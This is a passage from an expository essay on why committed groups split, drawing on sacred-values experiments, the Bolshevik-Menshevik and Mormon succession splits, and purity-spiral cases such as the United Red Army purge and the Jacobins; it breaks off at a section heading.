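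Symbolic concessions softened the absolutists' reactions. Among the students, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust, and among the refugees, they roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. Among the settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter. The participants did not become more confident that the deal would work, so the concession seems to have mattered for its own sake. The settlers' deal supports this reading, because its basic version already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so the Palestinians' giving up the right of return would have changed nothing in practice.

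The team also interviewed political figures on both sides in June 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, wanted Israel to apologise "for our tragedy in 1948" before negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, wanted Hamas to recognise Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state, and neither man asked for money.

These results are limited, partly because the participants knew the deals were hypothetical. Ginges and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. They report that symbolic concessions reduced the students' outrage but do not report a drop in the students' support for violence. The evidence that the settlers' average support for violence fell was weak (p ≈ 0.06). Some answers about violence were predictions of how the participants' own side would react, which may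 differ from what the participants themselves would support.

The same researchers have since found the effect elsewhere. Scott Atran, an anthropologist on the team, summarises studies with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, as well as Palestinians and Israelis, in passages reproduced by Library of Social Science (2016) and The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012). He concludes that material offers *can* backfire. The effect appeared for openly religious values, such as those attached to Jerusalem, and for values that had begun as secular, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. The finding therefore extends to other disputes, including some closer to a revolutionary party's than to a church's. Because the same team did this work, it confirms the finding less strongly than a replication by a different team would.

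Other work suggests that material considerations still matter to some extent. *What Sustains Wars*, a later account from this line of research, warns that trying to buy off devoted adversaries could backfire, but allows that people competing for power and resources may also do a good deal of calculating. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* tested whether information about the harm of continued conflict changes Israelis' attitudes. It found partial support for this effect, with information about losses having more influence than information about gains. Among non-religious Israelis, the argument that could change minds was a threat to democracy, which is another value rather than a payment. The study does not directly test whether offers of payment backfire, because it told people about the harm of conflict rather than offering to pay them.

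The participants in these experiments were not deciding whether to leave a party or a commune. *Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada* describes Atran's account, in which people react angrily to offers under three conditions: the position marks who belongs to the group, members identify strongly with the group, and they feel that it is under threat. Many sects and vanguard parties meet all three. If the findings carry over, a leader who offers a doctrinal opponent a well-paid post may confirm the opponent's suspicion that the leadership has sold out. Publicly acknowledging that the opponent's position is honourable might cost less and achieve more. The Church of England's "two integrities" is such an acknowledgement, though it also came with practical arrangements.

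### Are these disputes really indivisible?

Hirschman's distinction is less sharp than it appears. Young points out that people can divide almost anything, and call a thing indivisible when dividing it would destroy much of its value. Often they can divide the rights to it instead. A wall through Jerusalem would be close to sacrilege, but a council of its religious and ethnic groups could govern the city while neighbourhoods ran their own services and everyone had access to the holy sites. When the University of Louvain in Belgium split into Flemish and French-speaking universities, the two sides divided the library by taking alternate volumes from each shelf. This broke up sets of journals, but they then traded until they had complete sets again.

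Moral questions can also have middle positions. A blog post republished by Pollux (2023) cites a survey in which 73 per cent of respondents thought abortion should be legal at six weeks of pregnancy, 51 per cent at fifteen weeks and 27 per cent at twenty-four. Only a minority would always allow it or always forbid it, so legislators can bargain over the number of weeks. *Principled Compromise and Abortion controversy* (May, 2005) argues that disagreement with reasonable people gives nobody a principled reason to compromise on abortion policy. But people can compromise for practical reasons, such as wanting to keep their group together. This is difficult for small committed groups because they probably recruit from the minority at the ends of the scale.

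People also have a motive to exaggerate how indivisible a dispute is. A Blue supporter who would settle for 15 units may say that no sum would be enough, in the hope of getting 25. All the settlers in the 2007 study opposed giving up land, but more than half did not rule it out under extreme circumstances. In a negotiation, those settlers might have sounded just like the absolutists. But bluffing does not easily explain the absolutists' reactions, because someone holding out for a better price should not like a deal less when the offer goes up.

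Even sincere absolutists may accept a different kind of exchange. The earlier laboratory studies found that people who would not trade a sacred value for money might trade it for another sacred value, and the symbolic concessions worked similarly. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod surveyed the same three populations and interviewed leaders, and they suggest that negotiators can sometimes overcome these barriers by reframing the values at stake. Such concessions are hard to arrange in advance, because each side has to know what the other holds sacred and be willing to say something that may offend its own supporters.

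Selfish people also have disputes over things that cannot be divided. Young opens with Jeremy Collier's remark that an office "cannot be apportioned out like a common", and two ambitious officers cannot both be president. They differ from the two doctrinal camps in what the loser will accept instead. An officer who wants the presidency for the salary and the palace may settle for an ambassadorship and a generous pension, but these are of little use to a rival who wants to decide what the group will teach.

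## Leadership rivalry and the right to interpret the doctrine

A rival who wants to decide what a group teaches can also win followers by appealing to beliefs they already hold. The leader of a group with a doctrine justifies orders by a text or principle that every member has accepted. If a rival argues that an order contradicts the doctrine, members can check the argument themselves, and the firmest believers have the most reason to act on it. They can disobey the leader and still think of themselves as the loyal ones. An officer plotting against a junta usually has to promise posts and money, and potential followers have to worry about whether the officer will keep those promises.

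Reading the doctrine rarely settles the argument, because a doctrine has to cover situations its founders did not foresee. *Schism* observes that most groups' values are vague enough for members to disagree about what those values require in practice. It adds that no body has a monopoly on religious authority in American Protestantism, so almost anyone can accuse anyone else of heresy. Schisms often followed when such accusations coincided with popular discontent.

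A leader can answer a challenger on the merits, but this concedes that a better argument could win. The leader can instead claim a special right to interpret the doctrine, but that gives ambitious members something new to compete for.

### When rivals have several grounds for a claim

In *Salvation and Protest* (1979), the sociologist Roy Wallis explained schism in terms of legitimation, the grounds on which a leader or faction claims the right to be followed. People who break away need such grounds because they have to explain why anyone should follow them rather than the existing leader. Wallis therefore expected groups to split more readily when more grounds are available or when more people can use them.

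Wallis took his list from Max Weber, who distinguished three grounds for authority. Traditional authority rests on custom or descent, as when a founder's son inherits the leadership. Charismatic authority rests on a personal gift that followers believe in, such as prophecy. Rational-legal authority rests on rules and offices, as when a vice-president takes over from a president. A group that recognises all three gives three different people a plausible claim to lead it.

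How many people can claim authority on each ground also matters. Wordtrade gives Wallis's example of a Spiritualist church where several mediums can receive messages from the spirit world, and any of them can use a message to justify founding a new church. If only one person may receive messages, a would-be rival must first persuade the others that the gift has passed to someone else.

According to Jorgensen, in *Dissent and Schism in the Early Church*, Wallis's theory can also explain some older findings. Researchers had proposed that large and varied groups split more often and centralised ones less often. In Wallis's theory, this is because size and variety tend to increase the available grounds for claiming authority, while centralisation reduces them.

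The theory risks becoming circular. Nearly every breakaway leader finds some justification for splitting, so anyone looking back at a schism will find that grounds for it existed. To test the theory, researchers would have to list the grounds that members accepted before a dispute began, and do the same for groups that stayed together.

### Fighting over the doctrine or for the leader's favour

If Wallis is right, a leader who personally embodied the doctrine would be very hard to challenge from inside. *Charisma and Factionalism in the Nazi Party* (Nyomarkay, 1967) argues that Hitler was such a leader. Authority in the Nazi Party rested on his charisma, which placed him above the factions, and they competed for his support instead of trying to replace him. In communist parties, authority rested on ideology, so a faction could claim to understand the ideology better than the leadership did.

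In 1925 several Nazi leaders in northern Germany, among them Gregor Strasser, began drafting a more socialist party programme. Hitler rejected it at a conference in Bamberg in February 1926, and they gave it up. Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, writes that orthodoxy had meant adherence to Hitler since the mid-1920s, so no position within Nazism was compatible with a fundamental challenge to him. In 1930 Hitler reportedly told Strasser's brother Otto that "for us the Idea is the Führer". Otto Strasser left and founded a rival group, but few people followed him.

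Rivalry among Hitler's lieutenants was still intense. Burrin's *Charisma and Radicalism in the Nazi Regime* describes about a hundred officials who each answered to Hitler alone and tried to take powers from one another. Their power came from access to him, so none of them could gain by attacking him. Hitler also kept them apart, and during the war he forbade his ministers to meet, even for a beer.

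Stalin was more open to challenge from within because, as Kershaw describes him, he represented one party line among several and one interpretation of Marx and Lenin among others. Lenin's party had banned factions in 1921, but Stalin's colleagues still knew the same texts. Kershaw sees some rational basis for Stalin's fear of rivals, although paranoia carried the purges far beyond it. Hitler thought Stalin must be mad to carry them out. Hitler did purge the stormtroopers' leaders in 1934, but this was an exception, and Kershaw judges that he agreed to it late and reluctantly.

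Kershaw is a historian of Germany and took the Soviet half of this comparison from other scholars. Two dictatorships are also a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides the basis of their leaders' authority. For example, Hitler was popular for most of his rule and had the support of an army and a civil service he had inherited.

Relying on one person's charisma also makes a group harder to sustain once that person is gone. The Soviet system outlived Stalin because the party and its doctrine existed apart from him. Kershaw doubts that the Nazi regime could have outlived Hitler in the same way, though Germany's defeat meant this was never tested.

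### The Russian Social Democrats in 1903

The rivalry that produced Lenin's Bolsheviks began among people who had just agreed on a programme. The Russian Social Democratic Labour Party (RSDLP) held its second congress in July and August 1903, starting in Brussels and moving to London because of police harassment. According to the editors' notes to Lenin's *Second Congress of the RSDLP* (1903), 43 delegates attended from 26 organisations. Eight of them had two votes each, for a total of 51 votes.

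The strongest group at the congress was the circle around *Iskra* ("The Spark"), a newspaper that Lenin, Julius Martov and others had founded abroad in 1900. Cliff, a Trotskyist writer sympathetic to Lenin, recounts that by the end of 1901 the editors had nine agents travelling secretly around Russia, linking up local groups and founding new ones. Whoever edited *Iskra* therefore both interpreted the party's doctrine and ran much of its organisation.

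Lenin and Martov first clashed in public over who should count as a member. Both wanted members to accept the programme and support the party financially. Lenin's draft also required them to take part personally in one of the party's organisations, while Martov's required only that they regularly and personally assist the party under the direction of one. A sympathetic professor who hid documents for a local committee but belonged to no party body would be a member only under Martov's rule.

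Critics objected that the party could not control such people. According to the minutes, *Russian Social-Democratic Labour Party Second Congress*, Martov replied that a committee could watch over anyone to whom it had given a task. He thought Lenin's rule was unworkable because it allowed no organisations in the party except official party organisations. The delegates adopted Martov's version by 28 votes to 22, with one abstention. The minutes record that in a later session his side also won a vote, by 26 to 24, on how the leading bodies could co-opt new members.

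Seven delegates then walked out. Five belonged to the Bund, an organisation of Jewish workers, and left because the congress would not recognise it as those workers' sole representative in the party. The other two were "Economists", Marxists who stressed the struggle for better wages and conditions, and left when the congress recognised a pro-*Iskra* league as the party's only organisation abroad. By the thirtieth session, the RSDLP minutes list only 36 delegates, with 44 votes. Most of those who left had voted with Martov on membership, so Lenin's side now had a majority of about 24 to 20. His supporters became known as Bolsheviks, from the Russian word for majority, and Martov's as Mensheviks, from the word for minority.

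Lenin used this majority to change *Iskra*'s editorial board, which the RSDLP rules allowed the congress to appoint. He proposed to keep three of the six editors (himself, Martov and Georgy Plekhanov) and drop Pavel Axelrod, Vera Zasulich and Alexander Potresov. The proposal passed, but Martov refused to serve without the three who had been dropped. On the smaller board, Lenin and Plekhanov could have outvoted him.

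History Today's *The Bolshevik-Menshevik Split* attributes the change to Lenin's determination to gain complete control of the party's central bodies. Lenin's admirers attribute it to the workload. A history on the Marxist site communist.red points out that the three he kept did most of the editing while the others did very little. The two explanations are compatible, since Lenin could have wanted control and also had colleagues who did little work.

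Each side could justify its position, as Wallis would expect, and both could quote Marx. Lenin had the vote of a congress held under rules that both sides had accepted. Martov could appeal to the standing of Axelrod and Zasulich, who had helped found Russian Marxism twenty years earlier. Within months, Plekhanov changed his mind and brought the old editors back. Lenin, who had resigned from the board, lost control of the paper. The two factions formally reunited in 1906 and separated for good in 1912.

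### The Mormon succession after 1844

Joseph Smith founded his church in New York State in 1830, after announcing that he had translated a new scripture, the Book of Mormon, with divine help. Smith's claim to lead rested on revelation, and other members soon reported revelations too. One of them, Hiram Page, said he received messages through a stone. In September 1830 Smith rebuked two prominent members for believing Page's messages. In 1836 the church expelled a ten-year-old, James Brewster, for unauthorised communication with an angel. Brewster founded a splinter group twelve years later.

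Jorgensen uses this history to test Wallis's theory. Smith gradually reserved revelation for himself and built a hierarchy of offices below him. Between 1841 and early 1844, few members tried to form separate churches, although Smith was introducing plural marriage and other changes that many of them disliked. Most of the disaffected left. In Jorgensen's view, they had a grievance but too few grounds to claim authority for a new church. One group that opposed plural marriage did found its own church in 1844, so the shortage of grounds did not prevent schism altogether.

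A mob killed Smith in an Illinois jail on 27 June 1844. He had not clearly named a successor, and the church had never needed a procedure for choosing one. The historian D. Michael Quinn later identified eight methods of succession that members could support with something Smith had said or done. Two were personal appointment and descent, and the other six depended on church offices or councils. The history site Mormon Stories mentions one revelation that readers could interpret in at least three ways, and a note by Smith's clerk that named Smith's brother Samuel.

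Four of the rivals show how different the grounds could be:

| Claimant | Ground for the claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Brigham Young and the Twelve Apostles | The Twelve were the senior body now that Smith's death had dissolved the First Presidency | Young led the largest group to Utah |
| Sidney Rigdon | He was the last surviving member of the First Presidency, the church's highest office | The church expelled him, and the one he founded in 1845 lasted two years |
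| James Strang | He produced a letter of appointment, supposedly from Smith, and reported instructions from an angel | His colony grew to about 2,000 people, and two followers killed him in 1856 |
| Joseph Smith III | He was the founder's son and had received a blessing from him as a child | In 1860 he became president of the Reorganized Church, now the Community of Christ |

Rigdon and Young put their cases to a mass meeting in Nauvoo on 8 August 1844. Rigdon offered to be the church's "guardian", and Young proposed that the Twelve lead it for the time being. Neither claimed to be a new prophet. The meeting chose the Twelve by an overwhelming majority, and one apostle's journal, cited in the Joseph Smith Papers, records a unanimous vote. Many Mormons later recalled that Young had taken on Smith's voice and appearance as he spoke. But Richard Van Wagoner argues, according to Mormon Stories,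 that no source from 1844 mentions this and that the first public reference dates from 1857. The story may therefore be better evidence of how Young's followers later justified his leadership than of why they voted for him.

In *The Politics of Schism*, the political scientist Potz (2016) concludes that conflicts over authority were the most important cause of Mormon schisms. Potz treats religious power as an unequal exchange. Church leaders offer salvation, and believers give obedience because they have nothing equivalent to offer in return. Believers who find this too demanding can try to seize control of the church, stop wanting what it offers, or look for it elsewhere. Those who turn to a new provider, or become one, create a schism. The new church offers much the same salvation but demands less submission, and it has leadership posts to fill.

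One of Potz's examples is Lyman Wight, whom Smith had sent to look for land in Texas. After Smith's death, Wight refused to rejoin the main church in Utah or to recognise the Twelve's authority over him. His settlement had a temple and practised plural marriage and the Utah church's rituals. Alpheus Cutler similarly treated a mission to the Indians as a personal commission from Smith, and quarrelled with the apostle sent to supervise his district. Both men had held high office and could probably have kept a senior post in Utah, but they preferred to lead a few hundred people of their own.

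Jorgensen thinks Smith's offices reduced the church's risk of schism by restricting charisma. Potz replies that they also multiplied the bodies from which a successor could claim authority, since nobody had settled how those bodies ranked. The record of schisms fits both accounts. Jorgensen counts at least ten between 1830 and 1844 and at least twelve in roughly the next ten years. The annual rate rose by about two-thirds, though the church had also grown a great deal and was moving across a continent.

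### Is doctrine only a pretext?

Some rivals have much the same programme from the start. In July 2025 the British MP Zarah Sultana left the Labour Party and announced that she would lead a new left-wing party with Jeremy Corbyn, Labour's former leader. In September she opened membership of the new party, called Your Party, without his agreement, and he and several other MPs told supporters to cancel their payments. They were fighting over the membership system before the party had adopted any policies. In November its founding conference narrowly chose a collective leadership over a single leader. Sultana boycotted the first day because people who belonged to other left-wing groups had been excluded.

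In 2025 this was a contest between factions, since neither leader took followers into a rival party. The British left was still arguing about such exclusions the following spring. In *Break with diplomatic self-silencing*, Macnair (2026) opposed the bans on far-left groups that Corbyn's supporters had imposed and the former MP Claudia Webbe had defended. Macnair defended open factions as a matter of socialist principle, so a dispute over who belongs to a party can also become a dispute over doctrine.

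Cases like these make it seem that leaders want power and use doctrine as an excuse. This is hard to test because an ambitious leader and a sincere one would make the same arguments. But if doctrine causes a split, we should find that the leaders held their positions before they became rivals, that members chose sides more by belief than by personal ties, and that the two groups still teach different things years later.

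The timing of their doctrinal changes makes several Mormon leaders look opportunistic. Rigdon condemned plural marriage but briefly introduced it in his own church in 1846. Strang strongly opposed it and later adopted it. Cutler's distinctive teachings emerged gradually after the break, and Jorgensen thinks they served largely to set his group apart from Young's. But the members who left over plural marriage in 1844 formed their separate church while Smith was still alive, when there was no succession to fight over.

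It is less clear whether principle or rivalry came first in 1903. Lenin and Martov argued about membership before the congress voted on the paper's editors, which suggests that principle did. But communist.red reports that Lenin was considering changes to the editorial board before the congress met, so each man may have come to the membership debate knowing that a fight over the paper was likely.

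The evidence about followers is also mixed. In *Six Days in August*, Walker lists plural marriage, temple ritual and the apostles' powers among the important issues in the succession. Another historian, Ronald Esplin, traced the splits to such disagreements. Jorgensen answers that many Mormons who disliked the new practices went west with Young anyway, while people who shared nearly all of Young's beliefs, such as Wight's and Cutler's followers, dropped out. Most of Strang's best-known recruits had already quarrelled with Young or been expelled, so they would have had reason to welcome any alternative. Others stayed behind because they could not afford the journey. Plekhanov's change of sides is similarly hard to explain if belief decided the Russian split, since he backed Lenin at the congress and the old editors a few months later.

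To test for lasting differences, Potz compares the Utah church with eight splinter groups. Seven of the nine churches accepted the Book of Mormon, Smith's other revelations and his teaching about the last days, and the other two accepted them in part. Most also kept his priesthood system. Potz takes this as a sign that political motives mattered more than doctrine.

The comparison probably understates the doctrinal differences. Potz gives the Reorganized Church full marks for doctrine, but also reports that it rejected the belief in many gods, the temple endowment ceremony and baptism for the dead. Members who regarded these as corruptions would not have called the two churches' doctrine the same. Park and Jensen (2012) argue that Smith's theology in 1844 was full of tensions and could have developed in several directions. If so, rival churches could accept the same scriptures and sincerely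 disagree about what followed from them. Potz examines only eight of the more than one hundred groups that trace their origins to Smith, and acknowledges that a political approach will neglect other factors.

Both splits continued after the dispute over doctrine was settled. The Utah church renounced plural marriage in 1890, which removed the Reorganized Church's main objection to it, but the two did not reunite. They still disagreed over succession, because the Reorganized Church chose only descendants of Smith as its presidents until 1996. In Russia, the reunited party adopted Lenin's definition of membership in 1906, at a congress where the Mensheviks had the majority, but the factions remained. By then they disagreed about larger questions, including whether socialists should join a revolutionary government. This suggests that the original dispute was not what kept either pair apart,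 though separate organisations also tend to persist for other reasons, such as property and habit.

Doctrine was the more likely cause of some later splits. When the Utah church gave up plural marriage, members who regarded it as a commandment eventually broke away to continue it. They had held this belief before the split, and their successors still practise plural marriage. Schisms in the same religious tradition have therefore begun with doctrine as well as with quarrels between leaders.

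In other cases the two cannot be separated, because the doctrine itself specifies who may interpret it. In 1869 a group of Utah merchants and writers, the Godbeites, criticised Brigham Young's economic policy and called for more mining. At their church trial they asked for the right to discuss such measures respectfully but freely. By their own account, the council replied that they might as well ask whether a man could differ honestly with the Almighty. They were disputing a policy, a leader's authority and an article of faith all at once, and they had to found their own church to continue.

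Even a leader who uses doctrine as a pretext needs followers who take it seriously. Strang may well have forged his letter of appointment, as most scholars believe, but hundreds of families moved to an island in Lake Michigan because they thought God had chosen him. Offering Strang a better post might have ended his ambition without changing what they believed. Young kept places in the leadership open to Smith's sons, provided they rose through the ranks like anyone else, but this could not satisfy members who believed the presidency belonged to Smith's family by right.

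## Purity spirals

Ordinary members can also compete over a doctrine. In a purity spiral, members gain standing by following the doctrine more strictly than others do, so the standard keeps rising.

The term *purity spiral* comes from political commentary. A dictionary entry for it quotes Matthew Sheffield, who wrote in 2016 that rival elites on the American right were competing to be the "true conservative". The sociologists Bradley Campbell and Jason Manning used the term in a 2018 book to describe infighting among activists. In an article about that book, UnHerd quotes a graduate student, Frances Lee, who had put so much effort into demonstrating purity that activism sometimes felt like a performance.

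The journalist Gavin Haynes (2020) made a BBC radio documentary about purity spirals and gave the definition that most people now use. In one, a community becomes fixated on a single value that has no upper limit and no single agreed interpretation. A church member who is asked for a tenth of their income has done enough once they give it, but when a party asks for revolutionary commitment, someone can always show more. And if members disagree about what commitment means, anyone can find a failing that nobody had noticed before.

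Haynes's main example is a quarrel among people who post about knitting on Instagram. Nathan Taylor started a hashtag to promote diversity in knitting, and it drew more than 17,000 posts. Over the following months, the campaigners came to define racism more broadly. In January 2019 a popular knitter compared going to India to a flight to Mars, and apologised at length after hundreds of comments. Another said she was taking a break from Instagram because of the bullying, and many denunciations followed. Taylor then published a poem asking everyone to calm down. Critics called the poem white supremacist, and he had a breakdown that put him in hospital. This is largely one side's account, because Haynes plainly sympathises with Taylor and none of the more than 20 leading campaigners he approached would comment.

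### How the standard rises

Suppose ten members of a sect have each given up a different number of comforts, from one to ten. Members admire anyone who has given up more than the average. They suspect that anyone more than three comforts below the average doesn't really believe, and the suspects leave.

| Stage | Comforts given up by each remaining member | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5.5 |
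| The most lax members have left | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7 |
| The three strictest give up two more each | 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12 | 7.9 |
| More members have left | 7, 10, 11, 12 | 10 |

The members who gave up one and two comforts leave first. Their departure raises the average to 6.5, although nobody has become stricter, and the member who gave up three then leaves. The departures would end there, but the three strictest members want to stay ahead, so each gives up two more comforts. The member who gave up four is now too far behind and leaves, which raises the average again, and the members who gave up five and six soon follow. The least strict of the four who remain has given up seven comforts, which was above average at the start.

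If there were only ten comforts to give up, the strictest members would run out of ways to compete, and six people would remain instead of four. Whether the value has an upper limit therefore affects how many people stay.

Members who fail to meet the standard have the most reason to propose relaxing it, so others may take such a proposal as an excuse. The economist Timur Kuran told Haynes that people who want to suppress dissent often punish even minor criticisms. Members who unite around a small objection might later unite around a larger one. Moderates who keep quiet cannot find one another and form a faction, so they leave one at a time or stay and pretend to agree. A purity spiral can therefore prevent a schism for a while.

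Moderates who copy the strict members in public raise the group's standard much as they would by leaving. The average member appears stricter, though nobody's beliefs have changed.

### Why people enforce rules they doubt

Enforcement can explain why people obey a rule they doubt, but not why they would punish others for breaking it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) suggests that they do it to look sincere. True believers despise people who obey only to fit in, so anyone who obeys for that reason worries about being exposed, and criticising a rule-breaker is an easy way to look like a believer. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story in which a whole town praises an emperor's non-existent clothes.

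Centola and colleagues built a computer model with 1,000 agents that either believe in a norm or privately oppose it. Each agent decides whether to comply with the norm and whether to pressure its neighbours. Believers have a strength of conviction, *S*, of 1 and always comply. Disbelievers' values of *S* are spread evenly between 0 and 0.38, so some give way easily.

The pressure on an agent is the number of neighbours enforcing the norm, minus the number enforcing its opposite, divided by the total number of neighbours. Enforcement has a cost, *K*, which the researchers set at 0.125. The decision rules are then:

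- A disbeliever complies if the pressure is greater than *S*.
- A disbeliever also enforces the norm if the pressure is greater than *S* + *K*.
- Agents who act on their real beliefs enforce them if *S* × *W* is greater than *K*, where *W* is the share of their neighbours who are doing the opposite.

If three of a disbeliever's eight neighbours enforce the norm and none oppose it, the pressure is 3/8, or 0.375. Nearly all disbelievers would comply under that pressure, and the roughly two-thirds with an *S* below 0.25 would also start enforcing. Their enforcement puts more pressure on their neighbours, some of whom start enforcing too. Eventually the believers see so much compliance that they can stop enforcing, and the disbelievers keep the norm going without them.

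Whether this cascade starts depends on what the agents can see. When every agent could see every other, a few believers failed to start one, because the disbelievers could tell that hardly anyone supported the norm. Five believers scattered among 995 disbelievers also failed when each agent saw only eight neighbours. But when the five were next to one another, they could set off a cascade through almost the whole population. Adding an equal number of disbelievers who never gave way did not prevent it. Cascades no longer occurred, however, once more than about one link in ten had been replaced with a random one, which connected distant agents.

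A commune or revolutionary cell of nine people might need only three believers for a cascade, even though everyone can see everyone else, which seems to make a cascade less likely. In the fully connected version of the model, a cascade needed believers to make up about a third of the population. If a small group like this has little contact with outsiders, its members are in much the same position as one neighbourhood of the model, where three committed believers can look like the beginning of a consensus.

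Centola and colleagues also let disbelievers gradually come to believe in the norm they had been enforcing, which made the norm collapse. The converts no longer had to prove their sincerity, and their new convictions were too weak to make them enforce the norm for its own sake. If real groups work this way, a group full of pretenders could enforce its norms more harshly than a group full of believers.

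The model can explain how a harsh rule survives with little real support, but its norm never becomes stricter, and a purity spiral also needs people who keep proposing harsher rules. Centola and colleagues also cite some contrary evidence from a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives by the sociologist James Kitts, who found that close local ties gave residents a *more* accurate idea of who supported the food rules. Residents admitted to their friends that they had broken the rules, which the agents in the model cannot do.

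### Testing false enforcement

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), Willer, Kuwabara and Macy tested the idea on students. In their first experiment, 52 students thought they were tasting wine with five other people over a computer network, but the computer simulated the others. Two of the three cups held the same wine, and the third held wine with added vinegar. Four simulated tasters praised one of the identical wines and rated the other about as low as the vinegary one, or lower. The student answered next, and then the fifth simulated taster disagreed with the majority by rating the identical wines equally.

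Of the 51 students whose data were available, 27 rated the second wine below an identical one. All the students then graded the other tasters' ability. Those who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter below the majority when they expected everyone to see the grades, but above the majority when the grades were private.

In the second experiment, 76 students rated a nonsensical passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as a hoax. The researchers attributed it to a distinguished Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Students who had first seen four other people praise it gave it 2.73. Those who joined in the praise marked down a dissenter in public, as in the first experiment, but in private they graded the dissenter about the same as everyone else.

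A third experiment found that criticising a dissenter made people seem more sincere. Willer and colleagues told 45 students about a person who had publicly praised the passage, and asked them to guess what the person really thought of it. Their guesses averaged 7.7 out of 10 if the person had also given a critic a low grade, and 6.3 if the person had graded everyone equally.

The participants were strangers with little at stake, and they lost nothing by criticising the dissenter. The 18 students in a pilot refused to go along with a majority that praised the vinegary wine, so people may enforce a false judgement only when they are somewhat unsure of their own. Willer and colleagues expect stronger effects in religious or military groups whose members depend on one another for approval, but they did not test such groups.

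### The United Red Army, 1971–72

The United Red Army formed in 1971 from two small Japanese revolutionary groups. The Red Army faction had money from a series of robberies, and the Revolutionary Left had guns from a raid on a gun shop. The police were hunting both groups, so the groups moved to cabins in the mountains. *Terror in Japan*, a history on the website Nippon.com, counts 30 people connected with the combined group. That winter, members of the group killed twelve of their comrades.

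The sociologist Patricia Steinhoff (1992), in *Japanese Social Organization*, reconstructed the purge from memoirs, trial records and interviews with survivors. The leader, Mori Tsuneo of the Red Army faction, owed his position to a talent for reinterpreting revolutionary theory to suit events. His deputy, Nagata Hiroko, led the Revolutionary Left. At a joint training exercise in December 1971, Nagata criticised Toyama Mieko, the only woman in Mori's contingent, for her feminine manner. Mori's group, unlike Nagata's, was not used to such criticism sessions.

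Mori was fascinated and turned the method into a doctrine. Every member had to become "communized", which meant confessing bourgeois attitudes to the group and then overcoming them. Anyone under criticism had to stay in the camp until they succeeded. Mori never said what a communized person would be like, but the members accepted the plan eagerly, and most expected it to be easy.

The penalties were mild at first. Three members did extra rifle practice while reflecting on their faults. Two others, Kato Yoshitaka and Kojima Kazuko, had to sit at a table and write about their failings. Mori then separated them, made them sit on their knees and denied them food. When Kojima said that Kato had molested her in the night, Mori had the group beat both of them. The beatings produced new confessions, which convinced Mori that violence worked, and he ordered the others to tie the pair to posts.

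Some members hung back, so Nagata urged them to join in. Mori also made it a principle that helping to beat a comrade was part of one's own transformation, so anyone who refused would show that they, too, had failed to become communized.

On New Year's Eve a member, Ozaki Atsuo, died after being beaten for two days while tied to a post. The others had not expected it, even though the group included nurses and a pharmacist. Mori announced that Ozaki had died of "defeatism", the shock of realising that he could not change. Steinhoff regards this as the point of no return. Members who rejected the explanation would have had to admit that they had killed a comrade for nothing, but accepting it meant that any later victim would also be to blame for dying. Eleven more people died over the next few weeks, including two whom the group sentenced to death in improvised trials.

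By late January, Mori had not accepted anyone's transformation as complete. Members had no successful example to copy, and almost anything they said could count against them. When Toyama told one meeting that she wanted to become a revolutionary and did not want to die, Mori took her fear of death as evidence that she had failed.

### Why the members did not stop it

According to Steinhoff, members had doubts but lost confidence in their own judgement because Mori's verdicts were so unpredictable. Expressing a doubt was also dangerous, because the others treated it as a sign of weakness.

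Two members of the leadership objected. After the third death, Yamada Takashi told Mori that confronting people with death did not seem to turn them into revolutionaries. Mori replied that a true revolutionary's spirit could overcome any physical limit, and Yamada gave way. Sakaguchi Hiroshi, who was married to Nagata, had mostly shown his disagreement by saying nothing. After five deaths he announced that he was sick of it all and wanted to leave the central committee. The others talked him into staying without discussing what had upset him. Neither man objected at a full meeting, so ordinary members had little chance to learn that any of the leaders agreed with them.

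Some members could have escaped while away on errands, but few did. Mori sent out people who did not know each other well enough to share their doubts, and kept couples and close friends apart. Some members were wanted by the police and had no money. Others felt they had to bring back the group's funds and report on their mission.

Much of this resembles the false enforcement in Centola and colleagues' model, since members could see one another's violence but not one another's doubts. But these members still believed in the cause, and most had come to the mountains because they sincerely wanted to become revolutionaries. Their commitment made it harder for newcomers who found the violence repellent to trust that reaction, so they concluded that they were lagging behind and tried harder.

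The group never split, even though it killed about two-fifths of its members. Nobody decided to end the purge. In early February 1972, Mori and Nagata left for Tokyo on business, and members sent on errands began to slip away. The police soon arrested both leaders. The last five members took a hostage in a mountain lodge and held out for ten days, and the police learned of the purge only afterwards.

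Steinhoff thinks Japanese customs made the purge harder to stop. Members deferred to formal authority, expressed disagreement indirectly and expected everyone to take part in whatever the group had agreed. But Steinhoff also thinks the basic process could occur in any society. Much of the evidence comes from people who took part in the killings and had reason to emphasise the pressure on them, though researchers can compare their accounts across the memoirs and trial records.

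### The Jacobins, 1793–94

The Jacobins were a political club whose members dominated the government of revolutionary France. In June 1793, armed Parisians forced the national assembly, the Convention, to order the arrest of leading Girondins. The Girondins were more moderate republicans, and many had once belonged to the club. That winter the Jacobins examined their remaining members one by one and expelled those who did not pass. In the spring of 1794 the government executed Georges Danton and his allies, who wanted to relax the Terror, its campaign of arrests and executions.

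In France, as in Mori's camp, the person who decided what counted as purity had more power than the person who practised it most fiercely. Danton's death fits the idea of a purity spiral, since people once seen as radicals were now seen as moderates. But less than two weeks earlier, the same government had executed Jacques Hébert and his supporters, who wanted harsher measures. Hébert would have been safe if the strictest person always won, but Maximilien Robespierre, the most prominent Jacobin, treated too much zeal as another form of treason.

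On 26 July 1794, Robespierre told the Convention that there were conspirators among its members but refused to name them all. Any deputy could now imagine that he was one of those accused. The Convention ordered Robespierre's arrest the next day, and he was guillotined the day after that. Unlike the members of the United Red Army, who had the same reason to be afraid, the deputies could meet away from their leader, learn that others shared their fear, and outvote him in a body whose authority everyone recognised.

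### Isolation

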